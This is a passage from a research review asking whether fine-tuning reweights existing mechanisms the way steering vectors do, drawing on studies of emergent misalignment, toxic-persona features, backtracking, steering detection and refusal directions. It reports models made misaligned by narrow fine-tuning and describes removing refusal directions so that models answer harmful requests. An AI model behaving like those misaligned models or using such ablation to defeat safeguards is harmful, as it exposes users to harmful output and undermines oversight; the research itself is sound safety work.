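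The steered model's harmful answers also contained less irrelevant code, averaging 11 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 40 for the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B. The average shift apparently left out much of what the model had learned about code. StrongREJECT also consists of openly harmful requests, so the vector may have weakened refusal more than it created malice. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so steering alone does not explain the result. The effect also depended on several directions. When Cao, Lou and colleagues limited the edit to the leading directions of the shift, misalignment rose steeply up to about four directions and levelled off at ten.

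Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI present stronger evidence of reweighting in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They built the dictionary from GPT-4o's pretraining data, so its directions existed before the fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, and looked for directions that had become more active in nine misaligned versions.

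The researchers picked 1,000 candidates from 2.1 million directions, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. They call the most effective one the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. They limited the steering strength in both cases so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

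These results come close to meeting two of the conditions for reweighting, since the direction produces the behaviour in the original model and opposing it suppresses the behaviour in the fine-tuned one. But subtracting a toxicity vector strongly enough might also suppress misalignment that had a different source. The dictionary also cannot contain a direction that fine-tuning created, so the method could find a reweighted direction while missing a new one.

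Another test takes a vector from the original model and checks whether it still works after fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) runs this test with an honesty vector in Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered an honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model reduced the misalignment and raised honesty above its original level. The later layers therefore still responded to the vector much as before, which counts against repurposing. The result doesn't show that a loss of honesty caused the misalignment, because an honesty vector might improve almost any badly behaved model.

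Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured how closely the activation shift on unrelated questions resembles the shift on training prompts. They used Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on insecure code or risky financial advice. They computed the main directions of variation in the shifts on training prompts and used them to reconstruct the shift on each new question. The reconstruction improved steadily with more directions, and with 128 its average cosine similarity to the true shift was 0.7 to 0.9. That is a lot of overlap in a space of several thousand dimensions, but reaching it took far more than a single vector.

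The resemblance was greater for questions whose activations had resembled those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this similarity explained 84% of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked, compared with 3% for a control using random directions. This roughly fits the gradient argument, because the effect of each training example on a new input grows with the similarity between their activations.

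### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

If fine-tuning adds a nearly constant vector, that vector should be visible even on texts unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for it in 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had become misaligned after training on bad advice, some had learned to play a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences.

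Researchers measured how fine-tuning changed a model's activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, and averaged the change separately for each position. When they scaled up this average and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats mentioned "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent that could see such results and ask the models up to five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but couldn't see the results identified it for 39%.

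This steering took place in the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show that the original model could already turn the shift into the behaviour. To test whether the fine-tuned model uses the shift, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of its activations along the shift with the original model's, as Blank and colleagues did. Predictions on the training data got worse in all three models, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two. The third, a small Gemma model, had changed so much that swapping in the original model's activations along any direction tended to do damage.

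The researchers conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by always favoring cake, and the training doesn't penalize it for doing so on other topics. This fits the argument that gradients from similar examples add up to a nearly constant update. *MetaSteer* (2026) similarly approximates the local effect of preference training as a fixed direction added to the activations.

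If overfitting causes the shift, more varied training data should also weaken it, and it did. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents reduced the traces substantially. With two ordinary texts per training document, steering with the shift had almost no effect beyond the baseline. A small Llama model also learned the false facts less well under this mixture, but the decline was much smaller in small Qwen and Gemma models. A strong constant shift was evidently not necessary for the behaviour in those two models. They may have learned to apply a similar shift only where relevant, or stored the facts in some other way.

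Training a base model into a general chat assistant left little or no trace of this kind. This weakens the forecast, because most of the evidence that fine-tuning resembles steering comes from training sets in which every example pushes the model in the same direction. Developers usually fine-tune on mixed data for several purposes at once, and a single vector may describe the result much less well.

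### Directions that depend on the input

Training for reasoning seems to need more selective changes. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) examines which tokens activate the directions in such an adapter. One direction responds to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables and exponents in mathematics, and another to position numbers in the names of molecules. These examples are hand-picked, but they show adapters whose strength varies sharply between tokens. The absolute cosines from the out-of-context reasoning study could not reveal this variation, because all of a rank-1 component's updates lie along the same line.

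The clearest report of new directions comes from Wang, He and Ling (2026). In *From Behavior to Geometry*, they asked whether LoRA creates new directions in a model's activations to separate word senses, such as "bank" meaning a riverside or a business, or reshapes old ones. They found new directions in the middle layers, at the tokens that matter most for the task. They argue that this explains why the tuned models do well on the kind of text they trained on but transfer poorly to other kinds.

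If that is right, fine-tuning can extend the set of directions a model uses even for a basic ability like telling word senses apart. But the original model might already carry the information in another form. It might separate the senses a few layers later, or through several weak directions that LoRA merges into a strong one. The same difficulty applies to Shuttleworth and colleagues' intruder dimensions in weight matrices. The case would count against the steering forecast only if a steering vector could also pick the right sense in the original model. A constant vector could hardly do this by itself, since it would push every occurrence of "bank" toward the same meaning. Steering may therefore fail for word senses, in which case the forecast would not apply to them.

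### Which vectors were available before training

Most of the vectors in these comparisons come from already fine-tuned models, so they can explain what training did but could not have predicted it. Researchers also choose the layer and steering strength that work best, which makes the explanation look better than if they had fixed both in advance.

A forecast needs a vector extracted from the original model, and such vectors often miss directions that can be found by training. Gröger and colleagues compared extracted vectors with a trained constant shift. They favoured extraction by trying six variants for each behaviour, tuning the strength of each, and reporting the variant that scored highest on the test itself. Extraction still came close to the trained shift only for writing in bullet points (0.88 and 0.89). For answering in French, talking like a pirate and sounding like a grumpy critic,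 the extracted vectors did no better than no steering, while the trained shift scored between 0.19 and 0.43.

Explanations of one training run might still help to forecast the next. The OpenAI group's directions were so consistent across misaligned versions of GPT-4o that their activity on a single prompt could separate misaligned models from the others. Researchers could choose a direction using nine training sets and use it to predict the effect of training on a tenth. The toxic persona sometimes became more active before the group's usual tests detected any misalignment, which could warn researchers during training but not before it.

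The original model's activations also contain some information about the outcome. Zhang and colleagues used them to predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer each question, and their predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. However, they fitted the predictor to scores from the fine-tuned model, so it would count as a forecast only if it also worked on a new training set. Persona vectors avoid this problem because researchers extract them from the original model before fine-tuning.

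## Causal tests: does the same output mean the same mechanism?

Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning shows what training changed, but not whether steering produced the behaviour through the same mechanism. Using steering to predict the effect of fine-tuning relies on the two sharing a mechanism, but they may not. Steering can succeed by a route the model does not otherwise use, or it can fail in the original model even though fine-tuning later uses the same direction. Researchers have found cases close to both by editing activations and tracing the effects through later layers.

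### A model that computes from an edited state

Shih and colleagues designed a task in which they knew in advance how a model should continue after a real change to its internal state. The model reads a list of moves and tracks a state with two parts. The first part depends only on how often each move has occurred. The second, a single hidden bit, also depends on the order of the moves, much as turning a book forwards then sideways leaves it in a different position from turning it sideways then forwards. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, which differ only in how the moves change the hidden bit.

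In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with LoRA to write down the state after every move before giving its final answer. They then stopped the model at one of these written states and edited the layer-12 activation at the token for the hidden bit. Within a space of 16 directions, chosen using the differences between the average activations for each state, they added the average for the opposite bit minus the average for the current one. The written text stayed the same, so a model that only reread it would continue from the old bit.

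The researchers scored only cases where the old and edited states lead to different bits after the next move. The model followed the edited state in 80% of cases for Q8 and 91% for D8. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or outside the 16 directions, had this effect in about 2% of cases, which means that the model kept computing from the original state.

An edit could also score well by pushing the model toward a particular next answer, so Shih and colleagues ran two more controls. In one, they kept the edited state and changed the next move. The model's answer changed to match, favouring the result of the actual move over that of the other move by 57 percentage points for Q8 and 68 for D8. In the other, they copied in an activation from a real example of the edited state in which a different bit came next. The model applied the current move rather than copying that bit in 80% of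 cases for Q8 and 90% for D8. Later layers evidently used the edited value to compute the answer.

The edit did not work without this training. In the pretrained model, and in a model fine-tuned on the same moves with only the final answers, the next bit matched the edited state at chance level. Yet all three models represent the current bit perfectly at that token, because the token is the bit. Training on written states made later layers use information that was already there. For D8, part of the computation may have existed too, since a linear classifier could predict the next bit from the pretrained model's activations with 75% accuracy, compared with 96% after training. For Q8, the accuracy rose from 54%, barely above chance, to 97%.

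### A different edit with a similar result

Shih and colleagues then steered the fine-tuned Q8 model with a function vector. They picked the five attention heads whose outputs most changed the next bit in the intended way, averaged those outputs for each value of the current bit, and added eight times the difference between the averages at the same layer and token. The model produced the intended next bit in 64.3% of held-out cases. Based on the answers alone, this looks like a slightly weaker version of the first edit.

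The two edits look quite different inside the model. The function vector was 2.19 times as long as the first edit, and the median cosine similarity between them was 0.254. Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the function vector's squared norm lay in the 16-dimensional space. The steering therefore did not directly copy the edit that the model had been shown to compute from.

It may still have worked partly through the same directions, because a small share of a long vector can be a sizeable push. With the median figures, the function vector's component along the first edit is about

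2.19 × 0.254 ≈ 0.56

times as long as that edit. Nobody knows whether roughly half of the original edit would be enough to flip the bit. Adding the parts of the function vector inside and outside the 16 directions separately would help to settle this. Shih and colleagues also allow that later layers could turn the outside part into the stored state.

A low cosine is weak evidence of a different mechanism. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared three vectors for controlling refusal, one contrastive and two trained, in each of two small models. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another. They then traced which connections between model components carried each vector's effect. In both models, roughly a tenth of the connections they considered could carry at least 85% of the contrastive vector's effect. The sets found for different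 vectors overlapped by about 90% or more, and each set also worked for the other vectors, whereas random sets twice as large carried less than 10% of the effect. Some overlap is unsurprising, since the vectors acted at the same layer and led to similar answers.

Shih and colleagues steered a model that they had already fine-tuned for the task. Their experiment therefore tests whether similar outputs imply similar mechanisms, which is an assumption behind the forecast. To test the forecast itself, they would need to steer the pretrained model first and then see what fine-tuning changed.

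### Steering vectors far larger than natural changes

Shih and colleagues also used function vectors on two models that they did not fine-tune. They used the very long vectors described earlier, for the past tense in Qwen and for English-to-Spanish translation in Llama. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a new word. In the shuffled prompts, the answers were shuffled among the examples, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They wanted the vector to make the model answer a shuffled prompt as if the examples were correct.

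As a reference, the researchers copied the last token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled one, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The model then gave the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table shows how much other edits raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, as a share of the increase from the reference edit.

| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
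|---|---|---|
| Correct activations, chosen layer and all later layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector at its usual length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The natural change is the difference in activations between the correct and shuffled prompts at the chosen layer. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and copying the natural activation did almost nothing, so steering cannot have succeeded by recreating that change.

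However, the comparison may be too harsh on steering. Shih and colleagues built the vectors from the outputs of attention heads in layer 13 or later but added them at layers 7 and 8. If the model usually moves task information to the last token in those later layers, the natural change at layer 7 or 8 would be small whatever steering does. Measuring the natural change just after those heads would make the comparison fairer.

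Two follow-up experiments provide further evidence that the vectors did not produce an ordinary internal state. In the first, the researchers added a vector and subtracted it again at a later layer. If the layers in between had turned it into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at layers 22–24 in Qwen or 18–25 in Llama. However, subtracting such a large vector could itself disrupt a representation that had formed.

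In the second experiment, the correct answer had one of two arbitrary labels, and the labels were then swapped. The unsteered models usually followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not switch with it. Part of the effect stayed with the same label, so the vector was not a general signal for "the correct answer".

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under assumptions about how models are initialised and trained, that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. This is weaker evidence that steering is unnatural than it sounds, because a model can receive only finitely many prompts of a given length, so their activations are separate points. Nearly any shift, however small, will miss all of them, so the size of the shift is more informative than whether it misses.

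For the forecast, the most relevant comparison is with how far fine-tuning moves the activations, which may be further than any change between ordinary prompts. Shih and colleagues did not fine-tune models for these two tasks, so training might have produced a similar shift. But steering vectors this long make that less likely, particularly for a light fine-tuning run.

### Backtracking: steering fails, but training reuses the direction

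Ward and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in their backtracking study. The reasoning model they studied, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on solutions written by a larger model.

The researchers collected the reasoning model's solutions to 300 problems and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran the base model and the reasoning model over these texts and recorded activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking step, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. For each model, they subtracted the average activation over the texts to get a vector. The two vectors were similar (cosine about 0.74), and both induced backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model.

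The result fits the view that fine-tuning repurposed an existing direction. The vector came from the base model but produced backtracking in the reasoning model, which would be unexpected if fine-tuning had built everything from scratch. Adding the vector to the base model did not produce backtracking. It should have if fine-tuning had only reweighted the direction, because later layers would already have responded to it in that way.

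The vector does more than raise the score of the word "Wait". When Ward and colleagues applied the output matrix to the base model's layer-10 vector, backtracking words did not score especially high. Vectors from later layers did raise those words' scores, but steered less effectively. Amplifying the existing activations, or adding vectors for other reasoning steps such as deduction, had much less effect. Random noise increased backtracking somewhat, so the reasoning model may partly be backtracking in response to any disturbance.

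Recent work suggests that such a direction could represent confidence. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models to rate their confidence each time they proposed an answer. Steering with a contrastive vector between high and low ratings changed the probability of words like "Wait" about as much as steering with a vector built from the model's own decisions to continue or stop. In Qwen 3 32B, the difference between steering up and steering down was 0.645 for the confidence vector and 0.641 for the other. Llama-3.1-8B might likewise already represent doubt, and fine-tuning might teach it to respond by backtracking. This is only a guess, since the study did not involve base models.

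Ward and colleagues caution that they studied only one reasoning model, which sometimes backtracks even where the direction is inactive. They suggest that several such signals may act together.

Their measure, the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", could also exaggerate the difference between the models. Suppose the reasoning model begins 2% of its sentences with "Wait" and the base model only 0.01%. If steering adds 3 to the logit of "Wait" in both models, it multiplies the odds by about 20. The rate rises to 29% in the reasoning model but only 0.2% in the base model, where a word count would probably miss it. In that case, fine-tuning would have made "Wait" more likely in general without changing how the model responds to the direction. Comparing the change in logits would distinguish this from repurposing.

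A broader study of reasoning makes it less likely that the base model's failure is only a matter of word counts. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors in base models for 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. While the base model solved a problem, a classifier taken from the matching reasoning model chose when to steer and which vector to use. For the same Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied, steering closed essentially none of the accuracy gap between the two models on three sets of maths problems (−3.4%, 1.2% and −5.5% of the gap).

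The results depended heavily on how the reasoning model had been trained. Steering closed about 76% of the gap on average for models trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for models trained wholly or partly to imitate example solutions. The clearest comparison involves two reasoning models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Maths problems | Gap closed, reinforcement learning | Gap closed, distillation |
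|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.6% | 31.8% |
| MATH500 | 59.8% | 14.8% |
| Hendrycks-MATH | 49.2% | 12.5% |

Control experiments with two of the reinforcement-learning models suggest that the particular vectors matter. Random vectors of equal length made the base model less accurate than no steering, and applying the original vectors to the wrong kinds of step closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. This fits the success of trained vectors in reinforcement learning for mathematics.

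Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. They may be right, but their result can't count as a confirmed forecast, because they treat the success of steering as evidence that training reused old mechanisms, and that inference is what needs testing. An independent test would have to examine how the trained models produce the same reasoning steps. The classifier also came from the trained model, so the mechanism that controls when to backtrack could be new even where the steering vectors work. The researchers acknowledge that, for distillation, their method may simply have failed to find good vectors.

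### Steering detection: an existing pathway leads somewhere new

Fine-tuning can also change where the later layers send a signal. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when a concept vector had been injected and to name the concept. During training, they added contrastive vectors for 500 concepts about two-thirds of the way through the network. Other training examples contained random noise or no injection. On 121 new concepts, the best model detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. It raised no false alarms on unsteered prompts.

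To find out how detection works, the researchers followed the injected vectors through Gemma 2 9B. At layer 28, where they added them, the vectors for different concepts pointed in different directions. By layer 41, the resulting changes in the activations had turned toward a shared detection direction, with the average cosine rising from about 0.2 to 0.75. A simple formula predicted most of this rotation:

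change at layer 41 ≈ Av + b

Here v is the injected vector, and the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every concept. After the formula was fitted on 140 concepts, its predictions for 28 new ones had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual changes.

Then they skipped the intermediate layers and added the predicted change directly at layer 41. The model's probability of reporting an injection was 0.503, almost the same as after a normal injection at layer 28 (0.502). Adding the original concept vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, slightly below the 0.348 with no injection. The model therefore needs the layers in between to turn the concept vector into something it can report.

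The original Gemma model transforms injected vectors in a similarly regular way. The same kind of formula reached a cosine of 0.79 for the original model and 0.83 for the fine-tuned one. But adding the change predicted for the original model to the fine-tuned model did not trigger detection. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning redirected an existing pathway toward a new output. This counts here as repurposing, because the concept vectors were available before training and later layers learned to use them differently.

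The evidence for a changed response is stronger than the evidence for a specific existing pathway. In most neural networks, small changes to an early activation have roughly linear effects later on, so a linear formula could work fairly well in the original model even if it had no mechanism related to detection. The study also didn't test how well steering would have predicted the result of fine-tuning. Such a test would add the fine-tuned model's detection direction to the original model and check whether it starts to report injections. If it does, the original model already had the last step, from that direction to the answer, and fine-tuning built only the route leading to it.

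### Checking what a steering vector does

These cases suggest some easy checks to run before using successful steering as a forecast. One is to measure how much activations usually differ between inputs with and without the behaviour, start with a steering vector of that length, and lengthen it gradually. If the vector works only at dozens of times that length, its success should count for less.

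The path that steered activations take can matter as well as how far they move. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that moving activations along a curved surface fitted to the model's natural activations produces more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. Curved paths suit circular concepts like the days of the week.

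*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a tiny network to show that a natural-sized edit can still work through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. For an input x, the network sets its three hidden units to a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and outputs 2b + c, which equals x. Only c carries the input to the output, because a has no effect on the output and b, which could affect it, is always zero.

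On the input 1, the network's state is (1, 0, 1). Suppose we want it to behave as if the input were 3, which would give (3, 0, 3), but we copy over only the component along the diagonal between a and b. The difference between the two states is (2, 0, 2), and its component along this diagonal is (1, 1, 0). Adding that to the original state gives (2, 1, 1), so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The answer is right and the edit is smaller than the natural change, but it works by switching on b, which the network never uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any part of a model, like b, that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour during an intervention.

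Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested ways to detect such pathways by planting them in four language models. The planted pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful edits depended on them. For edits that changed whether a model continued with "he" or "she", two common measures of how far an activation is from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying which edits depended on a planted pathway. Those edits often looked more natural than the others at the point where they were made.

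Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. They reran each edited model while forcing the later MLP neurons to stay within the ranges seen on natural inputs with the same answer. If the effect disappeared, the edit had depended on unusual activity. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at separating the two kinds of successful edit, where 0.5 is chance. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Projecting the later activations onto nearby natural ones helped in some settings, but no version was reliable.

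Trained edits need this check most, because optimisation can use anything that produces the target output. When Liu and Chen trained edits in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the successful edits on the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on those pathways. Hidden pathways seem less common in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only for edits that the researchers had kept away from the task's main directions.

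The forecast can still be right if steering works through a hidden pathway. Fine-tuning also follows gradients, so it might activate the same unused direction and leave later layers unchanged. That would still be reweighting in the sense used here, even though the original model never used the direction without steering. Steering through an unnatural pathway is weaker evidence that fine-tuning will use the same one, and we would have to examine the fine-tuned model to find out whether it did.

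Another check is to copy the whole activation from an input where the behaviour occurs. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use this as a reference because it involves no training and transfers everything the model has computed at that point. They found that copying a single learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire activation. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of the whole, so if copying the direction has an effect of 3 and copying the entire activation has an effect of 1, copying the rest must have an effect of −2.

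Something similar happened in a small Qwen model that judged film reviews. Swapping the value of one learned direction just before the output had 2.98 times the effect of swapping the whole activation. The swapped values came from two real inputs, so the edit was not unusually large. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect instead of making the new answer as likely as possible. A trained vector's large effect may therefore partly reflect its training objective. Comparison with the whole activation also counts against the two language-task vectors, because copying the whole activation at the same layer had almost no effect.

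The most informative check is to vary what comes after the edit, as Shih and colleagues did by changing the next move. For example, if a vector is meant to make a model treat the user as a child, researchers could ask the steered model to recommend a film, explain a medicine label and plan a day out. If later layers use the idea of a young user, each answer should suit a child in a way that fits the request. If every answer only becomes short and cheerful, the vector probably controls style.

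Adding the vector to both the original and fine-tuned models and asking them the same questions would then test for repurposing. The comparison needs a control, because fine-tuning can change how a model responds to steering in general. After Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained Gemma 2 9B to detect injections, steering it toward wrong answers to factual questions worked 39.6% of the time, up from 14.1% before the training. Four other models also became easier to steer, by 4 to 14 percentage points. This is partly because the original models more often produced garbled text when steered strongly. A stronger response to the vector of interest is evidence of repurposing only if the response to unrelated vectors of the same length has not grown as much.

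## The case of refusal

Researchers have studied refusal more closely than any other behaviour that seems to depend on a single direction. They have steered refusal in base models and chat models, compared its direction before and after training, and fine-tuned models after removing the direction from their weights. No study combines all of these steps, but together the studies come fairly close to testing whether successful steering predicts that fine-tuning will only reweight existing mechanisms.

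### One direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues began this work by studying 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction that affected refusal. Removing it made the model answer most of the harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. These results are the evidence for calling the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

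The refusal direction is sufficient only in the sense that a large enough push along it makes later layers produce a refusal, and necessary only in the sense that the finished model rarely refuses without it. Other directions might also produce refusals, and further training might teach the model to refuse without this one.

The tests also don't show where the direction came from, because all 13 models had already finished chat training. That training might have made an existing refusal direction more active, connected a direction for harmful content to refusal, or built the whole mechanism. Any of these could produce the same results in the finished model.

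### Many directions with similar effects

Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages (the contrastive method), using a training objective that also penalised side effects on harmless requests. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 normally, 52.8 with the contrastive direction removed and 56.7 with the trained one removed. Part of the contrastive direction therefore seems to concern something other than refusal.

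They then trained whole sets of directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular unit vectors and no λ is negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions all control refusal. Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because the layers in between may turn activity along one into activity along another. The researchers therefore also looked for directions that stay nearly unaffected when they remove the others, and found several that control refusal.

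These results may overstate how many directions the model uses on its own. The researchers used the contrastive direction to generate the target answers for training, so they were searching for other ways to reproduce its effects. Optimisation can also find normally inactive pathways, as it did in models where Liu and Chen had planted such pathways.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted contrastive vectors for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of harmful content, such as hate speech or help with crimes, and of questions that were incomplete or treated the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of vectors typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

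Steering with any of these vectors had almost the same effect. By design, the unsteered model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones in the test set. In Gemma, every vector raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. At that strength the model refuses nearly everything, which would hide most differences between vectors, but the paper reports a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The clearest exception was the vector for incomplete questions in a Qwen model, which left both rates near 50%. The vectors did differ in the wording they produced. For example, those from questions about the model's personal life made it stress that it is not human.

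The vectors were much less interchangeable when the researchers removed them. In Gemma, removing the vector for any one category stopped at most 14% of refusals on a mixed set of prompts, while removing a single vector computed from all the categories stopped 81%. So most refusals can still depend on one direction, but a narrow set of examples may give a poor estimate of it.

A short calculation shows why steering could succeed with a poor estimate while removal fails. Suppose later layers read refusal from a direction u, and the researchers' direction d has a cosine of 0.5 with u. Adding αd gives a push of 0.5α along u, so doubling the strength makes up for the error. Removing d from an activation along u leaves

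1 − 0.5² = 75%

of its component along u, and there is no strength to increase. Even with a cosine of 0.9, 19% would remain. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence about which direction a model uses, and so about which one fine-tuning will reweight.

Joad and colleagues also broke the vectors down with sparse autoencoders and found a small core of features shared across categories and a longer tail of features tied to particular topics or styles. The shared core would explain why such different vectors have similar effects.

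Another revision separates recognising harm from refusing. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, summarise 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Their interventions showed that under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in both respects, so a contrastive vector may mix the two directions. Chat training could leave the harmfulness direction unchanged and change only what follows from it, which would be repurposing.

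The effect of the refusal direction can also depend on what else is active. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports that steering a model toward a "compliant" persona suppresses refusal in the late layers. Adding the refusal direction in those layers restored refusal, but adding it in earlier layers did not. Fine-tuning that changes a model's persona might therefore change how often it refuses without changing the refusal direction.

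### Refusal before chat training

Some base models refuse harmful requests without any chat training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model raised the base models' rate above 88%. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusal in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers concluded that chat training had mostly strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

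The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. Its base version often refused by claiming not to understand or not to be able to help, and removing the direction did not stop these refusals. Removing the base model's direction from the chat version, Vicuna, also failed to stop refusals, although removing Vicuna's own direction worked. Chat training probably changed the mechanism more in this model than in the other two.

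One possible reason is that LLaMA 1 was trained on data from before ChatGPT's release, while the other two models' pretraining data may have included ChatGPT's refusals. If so, their pretraining already covered some of what chat training teaches. A commenter on the post reports that Pythia 12B, also trained on older data, refused only 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison most relevant to the forecast. They took a refusal direction from the base model Llama-3.1-8B and tried it in two models trained from that base: Meta's own chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Tulu, which a different group had fine-tuned on example conversations. The table shows how often each model refused.

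| Model | Direction taken from | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no edit | 21% | 1% |
| Base | base | 17% | 59% |
| Tulu | no edit | 99% | 1% |
| Tulu | Tulu | 79% | 100% |
| Tulu | base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | no edit | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Tulu | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | base | 95% | 8% |

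The Instruct model is close to a case in which the prediction failed. Steering worked in the base model, where adding the direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. After Meta's training, adding or removing the same direction had little effect. The base direction also had a very low cosine similarity with both of the later directions. Adding a longer vector might have worked better, but length doesn't affect removal, and the model still refused 95% of harmful requests after removal.

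The method can detect when a direction still works after training. Du and colleagues ran similar tests with a direction for whether a statement is true. On statements about cities, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.90 in the Instruct model, compared with 0.88 for the Instruct model's own direction.

These results may not contradict those of Kissane and colleagues, because the two groups mostly tested opposite transfers. Kissane and colleagues put the chat model's direction into the base model, where it worked, while Du and colleagues put the base model's direction into the chat model, where it mostly did not. Du and colleagues report the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, two of the models Kissane and colleagues had used.

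The base models' later layers could therefore already turn the chat models' direction into refusals, as reweighting requires. But the base model's own contrastive vector pointed in a different direction. For these models, the broad forecast that fine-tuning reweights existing mechanisms may be right, but the specific version is wrong about the direction. Tulu's direction also worked fairly well in the Instruct model, although different groups trained the two models on different data. The base model may have made some directions easier for fine-tuning to use than others, even though its contrastive vector did not point along them.

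In the smaller OLMo 2 1B, Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found a refusal direction that passed a removal test only after supervised fine-tuning, and later training barely changed it. But the base model hardly refused anything, so there were almost no refusals for removal to prevent. Adding the fine-tuned model's direction to the base model would have better tested whether the base model could already respond to it.

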